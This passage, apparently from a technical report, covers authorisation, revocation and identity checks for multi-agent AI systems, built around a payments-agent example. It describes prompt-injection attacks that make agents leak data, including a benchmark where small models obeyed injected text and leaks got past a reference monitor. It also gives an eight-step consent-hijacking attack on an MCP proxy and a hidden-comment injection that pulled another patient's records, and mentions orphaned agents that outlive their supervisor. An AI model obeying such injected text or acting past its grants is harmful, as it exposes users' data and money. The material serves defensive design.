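| Can somebody refuse the next agent before the handoff? | Not by default | Not by default | Yes, the server |

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, built a macaroon system for agents and measured it against token exchange. Adding one restriction, or caveat, took 0.01 milliseconds with a macaroon and 0.30 with an exchange, making the macaroon thirty times faster. It was ten times faster with ten caveats and two and a half times faster with a hundred. These differences are small compared with the time a whole request takes. In ten runs of the full prototype, a request took 10.8 seconds on average, of which the language model accounted for about ten. Veski and colleagues accept that authorisation is not currently the bottleneck,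 but argue that it will become one as models get faster and systems use more agents. Their design still needs a central server, because each service must check the macaroon with it before acting.

In a system as small as Alice's, a server that can refuse is worth the delay. Offline narrowing is more useful when an agent splits a job into hundreds of pieces or its helpers cannot reach the issuer.

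None of these formats determines how narrow a token should be. In CAPMAS, the server compares the user's request with descriptions of all available permissions and puts the closest matches, up to a fixed number, in the first macaroon. On a set of more than 3,100 permissions, this method included every permission the task required about 91% of the time and withheld 99.5% of the unnecessary ones. It selects whole operations, such as "create a payment", so it would not produce a limit of €120 unless somebody had defined a permission with that limit.

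A forgotten restriction is another risk, because a macaroon permits whatever its caveats do not exclude. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that adds a "delete" operation after issuing macaroons whose caveats never mention operations. Unless the service refuses deletion by default, the old macaroons now permit it. Veski and colleagues have every agent state what the next one may do, and the server permits only what appears in all those statements, so it refuses the request if an agent forgets to make a statement.

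### Three tokens for €500 each

Suppose the assistant holds a token for one payment of up to €500. It makes three child tokens with the same limits and gives one to each of three payments agents. No child token grants more authority than its parent, so every handoff satisfies the attenuation rule, but together the agents can spend €1,500.

The attenuation rule limits each token by its parent's authority, regardless of what the parent's other children hold. If the parent's limit is B and the children's limits are b₁ to bₙ, the rule requires only that each bᵢ ≤ B. Keeping the children within a total budget of B requires that b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B, which nobody can verify by looking at one token.

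Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give an example where this could matter. A user lets a coordinating agent plan a holiday on a $5,000 budget, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 of it. A booking service checks that the limits along the chain only get tighter. If the coordinator also gave $1,500 each to the hotel, restaurant and transport agents, the four could together spend $6,000, and every chain would still pass that check.

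One response is to divide the budget in advance, with tokens for €200, €200 and €100. The payments agents can then work without consulting anyone, but none of them can pay a €250 invoice, even while the whole €500 is unspent. The division also depends on the assistant not making a fourth child token, which it can always do because it keeps its original token.

The bank can enforce the total if it keeps track of what it has already paid. Every macaroon made from Alice's grant carries the same identifier n, so the bank can keep one running total for n and refuse any order that would take it over €500. It has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, if two orders of €300 arrive together, the bank could check both against a total of zero and pay €600. If the budget covers accounts at two banks, the banks need a shared record, or all orders have to pass through one service that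 keeps the total.

Even a limit of "one payment" requires a record of this kind, because a macaroon is a bearer token. If a payments agent presents the same macaroon three times, it is valid each time.

### How DelegateGuard represents a grant

*DelegateGuard* is a reference monitor, a component outside the language model that checks every governed action and allows or refuses it. It keeps a central record of every grant, including who holds what and who gave it to them. The record has no field for money, so Alice's budget would still need a separate total.

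A grant is a list of seven items, G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. The table shows each item for Alice's case. Labels describe kinds of data, and destinations are the places where an agent may send or write data.

| Item | Assistant's grant | Payments agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| h, holder | assistant | payments agent |
| p, purpose | pay-invoices | pay-invoices/73 |
| L, data labels | invoices, supplier details | supplier details |
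| O, operations | read, transmit, delegate | transmit |
| S, destinations | Birch Ltd payments, Alice's inbox | Birch Ltd payments |
| d, further handoffs allowed | 1 | 0 |
| r, revoked | no | no |

An agent may create a child grant from a parent grant only if all of these hold:

- purpose(child) ≼ purpose(parent)
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
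- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's. The symbol ≼ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or continues it after a slash, as "pay-invoices/73" continues "pay-invoices". The monitor also refuses if the parent grant is no longer active or has a depth of zero. The payments agent therefore cannot appoint a helper, which would have prevented the unapproved subagent described earlier.

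When an agent proposes an action, the monitor checks that the agent holds the grant, that the action's purpose, labels, operation and destination fall within the grant, and that every grant above it in the chain is still active. The first grant in a chain comes from a trusted component called the adapter, which translates the user's task into permissions, using templates in the prototype.

### The attacks and the remaining leaks

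The benchmark has five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. Each involves a handoff and one legitimate destination for the data. The attacker can place hostile text in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The text is meant to make an agent send data to an outside address, create a grant with extra authority, or act after revocation. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked cases. Each has a harmless counterpart, so a monitor that blocked everything would also block all the legitimate work.

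With scripted proposals, the monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. As the paper acknowledges, this only confirms that the code follows its rules, because every attack broke one of them. When two small open models then read the hostile text, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of them. Both models date from 2024, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a current agent would comply, but the monitor applies the same check to any model.

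A longer study used Qwen2.5-7B in 90 runs, half of them attacked. The agents exchanged free-form messages, and an agent could revise its plan once if the monitor refused its action. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84.4%) without the monitor and in 9 (20%) with it. The agents completed all the harmless tasks with the monitor in place. In one email attack, the model tried the forbidden address again after the first refusal, and the monitor refused again.

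All nine leaks occurred in code review. The study attacked each task nine times, combining three arrangements of agents with three channels for the hostile text, so every attacked code review run leaked. The other four tasks had no leaks in 36 attacked runs. The overall rate of 0.20 therefore depends on how many tasks like code review the benchmark contains, and it does not mean that every task carries a one-in-five risk.

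Code review differs because the worker has to post a comment on a repository where outsiders can read it. The secret is a security flaw that the developers have not yet made public. The worker's grant covers both this kind of data and the comment, so when the hostile text leads the worker to post details of the flaw, the action passes every part of the monitor's check.

In a separate set of scripted runs, a much simpler defence, a fixed list of permitted destinations for each task, reduced leakage as much as DelegateGuard did. The leak rate was 0.73 with no defence and 0.20 with either one. In ten further tests, DelegateGuard blocked every improper action and the fixed list allowed them all. In five of these, a worker tried to act after somebody had cancelled its task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The fall from 0.844 to 0.20 is therefore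 good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model, but the evidence for tracking grants and their ancestors comes from the ten smaller tests.

The results also depend on what the first grant allows. When it included one unnecessary outside address, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, and the monitor stopped only the 15 that involved revocation.

### Destinations that are both permitted and visible

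Proposition 1 in the paper shows why tighter rules of the same type would not have fixed code review. It applies to any monitor that decides using only a grant's holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and ancestry. If an active chain of grants permits a destination that an outsider can observe, some sequence of permitted actions can deliver any secret content there.

The proof has four steps:

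1. Choose a harmless action that the monitor permits and that sends data to this destination.
2. Replace the content with the secret and leave everything else as it was.
3. The monitor's decision depends only on things that have not changed, so it permits the new action too.
4. The outsider reads the secret at the destination.

Putting Alice's bank balance in the message to Birch Ltd, as in the earlier example, replaces a harmless "invoice 73" in just this way.

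The second step assumes that the labels stay the same when the content changes. DelegateGuard's tests could easily meet this assumption because the worker declared the labels on its own output, although the design assigns this to the software that fetches the data. If labels reliably followed the data, a grant could exclude the secret flaw from public comments. But tracking labels through a language model has the drawback described earlier, and a cautious system would block the harmless comments too.

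Checking content can block harmless actions as well as leaks. In the paper's test, a monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak in 26 further attacks. It also blocked four of the five harmless actions, because those tasks involved sending the same material to somebody entitled to it. The monitor knew exactly which marker to look for, which a real one would not.

In the same paper, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero when the researchers treated every legitimate destination as private. This suggests an easier remedy where the task allows it. A code-review agent could write its comments to a private draft for a person to publish, and a payments agent could leave the message field to ordinary code that inserts only the invoice number.

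### Cancelling authority during a task

Suppose Alice cancels the assistant's authority at 10:00, before the payments agent has finished. DelegateGuard marks the assistant's grant and all its descendants as revoked. It checks all of a grant's ancestors before each action, so if the payments agent has been waiting in a queue and resumes at 10:05, it can no longer send the order.

The monitor can enforce this because every action passes through it. A bank that checks tokens offline cannot learn of the cancellation. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation under purely offline checking "extremely hard or even impossible". They propose that services check online whether a token is still valid, and consider the added delay acceptable in most cases.

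Expiry limits the damage when news of a revocation can't be delivered. If the payments agent received a ten-minute token at 9:55, it loses its authority at 10:05. With macaroons, each holder can add an earlier expiry time but cannot extend the existing one. DelegateGuard's prototype has no expiry, though its design leaves room for one. Short lifetimes require frequent renewals, and a job that outlasts its token may stop before it finishes.

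There are several designs between a fixed expiry time and an online check of every order:

- The bank can delete the root key for Alice's grant, which disables every macaroon made from it. To cancel a single branch, the assistant must have planned ahead by adding a caveat that requires recent confirmation from a revocation service.
- An IETF standard of 2025, RFC 9770, defines a list of revoked tokens that an authorization server publishes and registered devices can query or subscribe to. It does not cover how the server learns that somebody wants a token revoked, so Alice still needs a way to tell it.
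- In UCAN, a system for delegation without a central server, any party that issued a delegation in the chain may revoke it. Nobody can withdraw a revocation, and a party that made one by mistake has to issue a new delegation. Services therefore keep a list that only grows, which they can safely copy from one another.

Some systems deliberately let temporary tokens keep working after the key they were derived from is revoked. Ory's *Token derivation security*, documentation from a vendor of access-control software, describes one such design. After a key is revoked, an application cannot derive new tokens from it, but existing tokens work until they expire. Ory's reasons are that applications can rely on a token's full lifetime, that revoking one key does not cut off thousands of active sessions, and that services can check tokens during a database outage. This may be acceptable for an agent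 that reads Alice's invoices. It is harder to justify for one that moves her money, since it could make many payments in a few minutes unless the bank also enforces a limit on the total.

Whoever builds the online check also has to decide what the bank does when it can't reach the revocation service. If the bank accepts orders anyway, an attacker can keep a revoked token working by blocking the connection. If it refuses them, an outage stops every payment. Refusing is safer for transfers that are hard to reverse.

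A builder can reduce the need for revocation by issuing authority in stages. In Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday example, the agents first receive tokens that let them reserve flights and rooms but not pay. Once the user approves the complete plan, the coordinator revokes those tokens and issues new ones for the exact amounts. Alice's assistant could likewise let the payments agent prepare an order on Monday but withhold the authority to send it until the invoice is due.

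*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that a check at the beginning of a task is not enough in long chains of delegation. If somebody changes or revokes a permission partway through, the change has to interrupt the agents already at work and any work they have handed to other systems. If the bank accepts an order on Monday for payment on Friday and checks the token only on Monday, cancelling the token on Wednesday does not stop the payment. The bank has to check again on Friday or let Alice cancel the order itself.

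### Agents that outlive their supervisor

Reid and colleagues use the term "orphaned instances" for agents that keep running after the agent that supervised them has stopped. Suppose the assistant starts three payments agents and then crashes. Their tokens still work because nobody has revoked them, but no program is left to collect the agents' results or tell them if Alice changes her mind.

Short-lived tokens help if only the supervisor can renew them, as in the system of Lampson and colleagues. If the payments agents must ask the assistant for renewal every ten minutes and the assistant crashes, their authority ends within ten minutes, even if nobody notices the crash. But they can continue indefinitely if they can renew directly with the authorization server.

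Ending an agent's authority does not stop the program. An orphan with an expired token cannot pay Birch Ltd, but it can still use computing time, send messages to other agents and act on data it has already read, so somebody has to find it and shut it down. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy its own identifier, so that logs show which copy took each action. These identifiers would also let the operator stop one orphan without stopping the payments agents it runs for other customers.

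This is easiest when a single organisation runs everything. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations work together, no single organisation can control the whole system. Alice's operator can revoke a token it gave to another company's payments agent, but it has to rely on that company to terminate the program.

If the operator shuts down an orphan that has sent its order but not yet recorded the bank's reply, a replacement may pay the invoice again. As in a failover, the operator should first ask the bank which orders it has accepted.

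## Detecting a substituted actor

A replacement started after a crash may have the same name and token as the agent it replaces. An impostor may have them too, so the bank needs evidence that is harder to copy. Which evidence works depends on whether the change is in the process presenting the token, the client that Alice agreed to, the person using her login, or the code and model behind an agent's name.

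### Another process presents a stolen token

According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker who takes a token from a client's storage or a server's log can make requests that appear legitimate. A sender-constrained token removes this advantage, because it works only for a party that proves it holds a particular key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, defined one way to do this for web requests. For Alice's payment, it has five steps:

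1. The payments agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it attaches a short signed statement, called a proof, that contains the public key.
3. The server checks the signature and puts a digest of the public key into the token.
4. With each order, the agent sends the bank the token and a fresh proof. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token.
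5. The bank checks that the proof matches the request and that the key that signed it matches the digest in the token.

A thief who has only the token fails at the last step. A thief who has also copied a proof can use it only for the same address and only for the short time the bank accepts it, and the bank can refuse any proof whose number it has already received. The bank can also require each proof to include a random value it has just supplied, so that someone who controls the agent for an hour can't prepare proofs to use the following week.

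The proof does not cover the body of the request, which contains the payee and the amount. If a compromised gateway between the agent and the bank changed the account number, the proof would still be valid.

Mutual TLS ties the token to the connection instead. TLS encrypts web traffic, and normally only the website has to prove its identity with a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the payments agent also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a digest of that certificate into the token, and the bank compares it with the certificate on the connection. The agent doesn't need a separate proof for each order. But many services decrypt traffic at a machine in front of the application. That machine then has to pass the certificate on, and the application has to trust it.

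Both methods show that the party using the token holds the right key. Neither shows that the key belongs to the payments agent, because any program can create a pair of keys. Workload identity fills this gap by giving each running program a name based on how and where it runs. SPIFFE is an open standard for such names, and SPIRE is software that issues them:

1. The operator registers a name, such as "spiffe://operator.example/payments-agent", and the properties a process must have to receive it. These might be a particular software package running under a particular system account.
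2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the payments agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity. It does not need a password, because the helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties.
4. If the properties match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate with its name. The certificate expires soon, often within an hour, and the helper renews it.

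The agent can then use the certificate for mutual TLS. SPIFFE also allows identities to be issued as signed JWTs, but these are bearer tokens.

*Delegation Without Trust* tested a small authorization broker that ties each token to an identity of this kind. The broker resisted eleven direct attacks on its design, including the reuse of a stolen token, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The paper comes from a company that sells a related product, but this result shows a limit of the method. Anyone who can run a program under the payments agent's system account on the right machine may be able to obtain the agent's certificate.

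A failed check is good evidence that someone has a token they shouldn't have, but it doesn't identify them. A successful check is weaker evidence, because the genuine payments agent would also pass it when placing the €480 order. An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to steal its key, because the agent will sign whatever the attacker wants to send.

The check is also only as precise as the name, so it cannot tell apart agents that share one credential. Even if each agent has its own credential, a payments agent that serves Alice in one session and Carl in another may use the same key for both. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) therefore ties each token to a session as well as an agent. If a token from Alice's session turned up in Carl's, a check on the key might pass, but the AGENTCAP gateway would refuse the token.

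Builders can base these arrangements on existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply workload identity and OAuth standards to agents, and defines no new protocol. Its six contributors work at companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon Web Services, and Lombardo is the specialist who questioned the splicing write-up. The document is an Internet-Draft that expires on 7 January 2027.

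### Another client uses consent given to the first

An attacker can also obtain a new token through consent Alice gave to someone else. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this attack on a proxy server, which connects many agents to an outside service.

Suppose the operator runs such a proxy in front of Alice's bank. The bank knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, "operator-proxy", whichever agent is behind it. The proxy lets new clients register themselves automatically. Each client receives its own ID and gives a redirect address, which is where the browser goes after a login. The attack then has eight steps:

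1. Alice connects her assistant through the proxy. The bank asks whether "operator-proxy" may use her account, and she agrees.
2. The bank stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, with a redirect address on the attacker's own site, and sends Alice a link that starts a login for that client.
4. Alice clicks the link, and the proxy sends her browser on to the bank under the name "operator-proxy".
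5. The bank finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
6. The proxy gets the bank's approval. It then sends an authorization code, which a client can trade for a token, to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker trades the code for a token that the proxy accepts.
8. The attacker can now use Alice's account through the proxy.

The proxy is the confused deputy because it uses its access to the bank for a client that Alice never approved. The attack requires the fixed client ID, automatic registration, the bank's cookie and a proxy that does not ask for consent itself, so eliminating any one of these conditions prevents the attack.

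The bank cannot detect the change, because both logins came from Alice's browser and named "operator-proxy". The evidence is at the proxy, which has a different ID for each client. PKCE, a protection that MCP requires, doesn't help here. It allows only the client that started a login to redeem the resulting code, and the attacker's client started this login.

The remedy is for the proxy to get each user's consent for each client. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the bank. If the user hasn't approved the client, the proxy must show a page with the client's name, the permissions it wants at the bank and the redirect address. The redirect address in a request must match the registered one exactly, because a loose match might let an attacker substitute a similar address.

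The proxy gives each login a random value and later checks that the bank returns the same value. It must store that value in the browser only after the user has approved the client. Otherwise, an attacker could build a link that skips the proxy's consent page and still passes the check. The value must also work only once and expire quickly, for example after ten minutes.

Consent depends on Alice recognising who is asking, but a client that registers itself can call itself "Alice's assistant". The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP discourages self-registration in favour of client ID metadata documents. Under that scheme, a client's ID is the address of a document on its own website (Model Context Protocol, *Client Registration*, 2026). The authorization server fetches the document and checks that it contains the same ID and the redirect address in the request. An impostor can still choose a misleading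 name, but it cannot use the genuine client's ID to have the authorization code sent to its own website.

Programs on the user's own computer are an exception. Their redirect address is usually "localhost", which on any computer refers to that same computer. A hostile program on Alice's computer could therefore use the genuine assistant's ID and receive the code there. According to the Model Context Protocol rules, metadata documents alone cannot prevent this. The rules require the server to display the redirect address's host name, and recommend an extra warning when a client lists only local addresses.

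### Tokens for one recipient only

A related substitution happens when someone uses a token issued for one service at another. Suppose the assistant has a token for a calendar server, and the server's operator sends that token to the bank's proxy. If the proxy checks only that a trusted authorization server signed the token, it will treat the calendar server as Alice's assistant.

MCP prevents this by restricting each token to its audience. The client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. This restriction works only if the authorization server supports it. It does not stop a thief who steals a token issued for the proxy and uses it there, or the attacker in the consent attack, whose token was issued for the proxy in the normal way.

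The Model Context Protocol rules also forbid token passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received to the next service. The proxy must obtain a separate token from the bank's authorization server. If it forwarded the assistant's token instead, the bank might assume the proxy had already checked it. The bank could also log the wrong party as the source of the order, and clients could easily bypass any request limit the proxy enforced by using the same token with the bank directly.

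Servers also need to be careful with the handles they give out for work in progress. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember a half-finished payment gives the client a handle, such as "workflow 73", which the client sends back with its next request. If the server accepts the handle from anyone, another caller can guess it and take over the payment. Under the MCP guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should store each handle under the user ID from the verified token. This prevents Carl's agent from continuing Alice's payment, but a different agent with a token for Alice still can.

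*Delegation Without Trust* counts these audience rules as partial protection against stolen tokens. It finds that MCP neither requires authority to narrow at each handoff nor provides a record of which agents were involved, such as the actor chains described earlier. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, explain that MCP authorization assumes a person approves access in a browser. But more callers are now agents with their own identity, acting for an absent user or handing work to sub-agents.

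The 28 July revision is still current. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, as updated on 16 November, includes finishing the rules for DPoP and defining how agents identify themselves and delegate. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next release, but the roadmap does not guarantee that either item will be in it. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up, so an operator has to test what a server enforces rather than rely on its stated support for MCP.

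### An agent uses the person's own login

In the cases so far, one piece of software took the place of another, but an agent can also take the place of the person. If Alice gives an agent her password, or lets it work in a browser where she is already logged in, her bank receives her cookies from her computer, and no credential in the request identifies the agent.

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are in court over this arrangement. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In November 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued the same month.

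Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. According to The Indian Express article *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep customers from using Comet because agents don't look at advertisements, and it presents the case as one about users' right to choose their own AI.

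In March 2026, a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet agent broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and temporarily barred it from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. To win under the Act, Amazon must prove, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because Comet needs a user's direction to use Amazon, so users, rather than Perplexity, accessed the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban would "impair consumer choice".

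Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" in its request. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the federal court in San Francisco, and Amazon can still ask the Supreme Court to review the August decision.

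The disagreement is about whether the customer's permission is enough or the site must also agree. Amazon has some support from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that users' permission did not protect a company that kept using their Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The August decision depended on who was accessing the site. Once the court had decided that it was the customer, Amazon's objection to Perplexity mattered much less, because Amazon had given the customer access.

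That reasoning fits an agent that carries out one purchase its user has just requested. It fits less easily with an assistant that reads invoices overnight and decides by itself when to pay, and a court might treat the two cases differently. Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents. That conclusion goes further than the decision, which concerned a temporary order under computer-access laws. A site may still have rights under its contract with the customer. The decision also does not give Alice's bank a way to tell whether it is dealing with her or her agent.

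The bank has only indirect signs of whether Alice or an agent is operating the browser, such as the name the browser sends, how fast the pages change and how the mouse moves. A browser can send any name, and agents can imitate human timing. Some people also use software that makes their behaviour look automated, such as tools for users who cannot operate a mouse. Confirming that Alice approved the payment on her phone would give the bank stronger evidence that she wanted it, but an agent could still have prepared the order.

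Reliable detection requires the agent to identify itself, for example through the authenticated delegation that South and colleagues propose. Developers have little reason to declare their agents if sites then block them, and sites that suspect other agents are disguised have little reason to admit the declared ones. The MCP maintainers list proof of human presence as a possible future topic. Such proof could let a server distinguish a person at a screen from an agent running alone.

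### Different code runs under the same agent name

A certificate may correctly identify a process as "payments-agent" even if someone has changed its program or instructions. Software attestation gives evidence of what is running, using the digests that Lampson and colleagues proposed for naming programs.

In the strongest form, a security chip or a protected area of the processor computes a digest of the software as it loads. The bank, or a service it trusts, sends the hardware a random number, which the hardware signs together with the digest, using a key the manufacturer has certified. The bank can then check that the answer is new, that it comes from genuine hardware and that the digest matches an approved version.

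Checking a digest against the list doesn't establish whether the software is safe or harmful. The digest also describes the software only as it was when it was measured. A program that loads correctly and then reads an invoice containing malicious instructions still has the approved digest.

An ordinary digest of an AI agent's program leaves out much of what determines its behaviour, since two agents can run identical code with different instructions and tools. In *Agentic JWT* (2025), Abhishek Goswami proposed identifying an agent by a checksum of its prompt, tools and configuration. The prompt here means the developer's instructions, which stay the same from task to task.

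The operator registers the payments agent's checksum in advance. A small library inside the agent's software recomputes the checksum while the agent is running, and the agent receives a token for its next action only if the two match. Each agent also has its own key, so it cannot use another agent's token, even in the same process. Workload identity usually covers the whole process, so it would not distinguish between the agents within it.

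The table shows which changes to the payments agent such a checksum would reveal.

| Change | Does the checksum change? |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits the standing instructions | Yes |
| Somebody adds a tool | Yes |
| The operator selects a model with a different name | Yes, if the configuration includes the name |
| The model's provider runs a different model under the old name | No |
| An invoice contains a hidden instruction | No |

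Goswami built a working prototype in Python and reported that it blocked replay, impersonation and requests outside an agent's scope, with a delay of less than a millisecond. The paper left a full evaluation to a later publication, so the prototype shows that the design can work but provides little evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

The library runs on the same computer as the agent it checks, so an attacker who controls that computer could alter the library to report the registered checksum. Hardware attestation of the library would make this harder. Routine maintenance also causes difficulty, because every edit to the instructions, even a spelling correction, changes the checksum and requires a new registration. If the operator automates registration to save time, anyone who can edit the instructions can also get the new version approved.

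### A different model answers behind the same name

Most operators do not run the language model themselves. The payments agent sends text to a provider's API, the interface through which programs use the model, and receives a reply. The provider may have replaced the model with a smaller one, or compressed it to save money. The operator could not detect this by checking a digest of its own software, but might detect it by running a statistical test on the replies.

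In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. One reply is not enough, because models choose words partly at random and often answer the same prompt differently.

The test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let x and x′ be two replies from the reference model to a prompt, and y and y′ two replies from the API. A function k scores how similar two replies are. In its simplest successful form, k counts the positions at which the two texts agree. The squared discrepancy is:

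D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

E means the average over many replies. If both sources have the same distribution, a reply from one is on average as similar to the other source's replies as to other replies from its own source, and D² is zero. If the provider has changed the model, replies from the same source tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the other source's replies, and D² rises.

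Chance alone makes the measured D² differ a little from zero. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recompute D². If the original D² is higher than 95% of the recomputed values, the tester reports a change. This produces a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged model.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on changes that included compression, watermarking and further training. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies with a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. The finding is too old to show what those providers do now, and a difference doesn't show intent, since a provider may have compressed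 a model or set it up wrongly.

An operator that runs the test daily with a 5% false-alarm rate can expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model never changes. A stricter threshold would reduce these but miss more real changes, unless the operator also collected more samples. It is usually better to treat a single alarm as a reason to test again than as proof of a change.

A provider can also make detection harder by replacing the model for only some requests. If a share f of the replies comes from the substitute, D² is f² times what it would be if all of them did, so substituting one reply in ten reduces it to a hundredth. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined this tactic and several others, and found that tests based on text alone are weak against small changes and against providers that try to avoid detection. A provider that recognises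 the test prompts can send them to the genuine model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it sends each prompt to the API only once and the prompts can resemble ordinary requests. The tester generates many replies to the same prompt with the reference model, scores every reply, and notes where the API's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to take any rank. Over many prompts, too many high or low ranks indicate a change.

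Some APIs also return the probability that the model assigned to each token, which contains more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues requested one token of output at a time and tracked the average of these probabilities. They report detecting changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many providers do not return the probabilities, and a dishonest provider could make them up.

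If the model's weights are open, the operator can run a copy and check whether the API's replies match. If the model is closed, the operator can only compare the API's current replies with earlier ones. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the earlier replies came from the advertised model. Alice's bank can't run either test, because it receives payment orders and never communicates with the model.

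Attestation by the provider's hardware would be more direct. A protected processor could sign a digest of the model's weights along with the reply. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising remedy. The provider would have to install the hardware and publish the expected digest, so the method suits a cooperative provider better than one that wants to conceal a substitution.

### Disclosed and undisclosed fallback

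Providers and operators also change models openly. If the usual model is overloaded or refuses a request, the software may send the request to a fallback model. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lets a developer list fallbacks in order of preference and states in each reply which model produced it. An operator that uses this feature has agreed to the change in advance and can see when it happens.

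An undisclosed fallback returns the same type of answer as a disclosed one, but under the main model's name. The two look alike in a statistical test because in both cases some replies come from a different distribution. To distinguish them, the operator has to record the model name returned with every reply and group the samples by that name. If the replies under the main model's name match its reference and the others carry the fallback's name, the provider is using the fallback as disclosed. If replies under the main model's name fail repeated tests, something has changed without notice.

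The model behind a name can change while the name stays the same. Some providers offer a general name that always points to their latest version, alongside names for fixed versions. An operator that chose the general name has accepted upgrades, but one that chose a fixed version has reason to complain if the model's behaviour changes.

Disclosure may also stop at the operator, who knows that a smaller model handles one payment in twenty while Alice believes the model she tried out handles all of them. As with a model upgrade, her grant determines whether the change is legitimate. If she approved one model for payments, the operator should configure the agent to stop when that model is unavailable, since a €420 invoice can usually wait a few hours.

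## Checking each action outside the model

A payment can pass every identity check and still be wrong. The payments agent may run approved code on the approved model, hold its own key and present a valid token for Alice's account, yet be about to send €480 to the stranger because the assistant has read the invoice with the hidden line. To stop the payment, some component other than the model has to examine the order before it reaches the bank.

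### Three checks on a tool call

An agent acts by producing a tool call, which names a tool and the values, or arguments, to use with it. For Alice's honest invoice, the call might be `send_payment(payee="Birch Ltd", amount=420)`. Capability gating limits which tools the agent can call. "Capability" here means an available tool, not the kind of reference that Hardy wanted. A format check confirms that the arguments have the right type, such as a number for the amount. Per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may make a particular call, with these values, for this customer.

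| Proposed call | Capability gating | Format check | Per-call authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Alice's account | Refuses | Not reached | Not reached |
| Pay Birch Ltd "the usual" | Allows | Refuses | Not reached |
| Pay the stranger €480 | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| Pay Birch Ltd €420 | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Instructions in the prompt are a poor substitute for a check outside the model. Quarkslab, a security company, showed this with a mock medical assistant. Patient 1 logged in and asked for patient 2's records, and the assistant fetched them. After the developers added a line to the prompt limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient, the same request failed. Patient 1 then submitted a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's full history, and the assistant fetched the records again.

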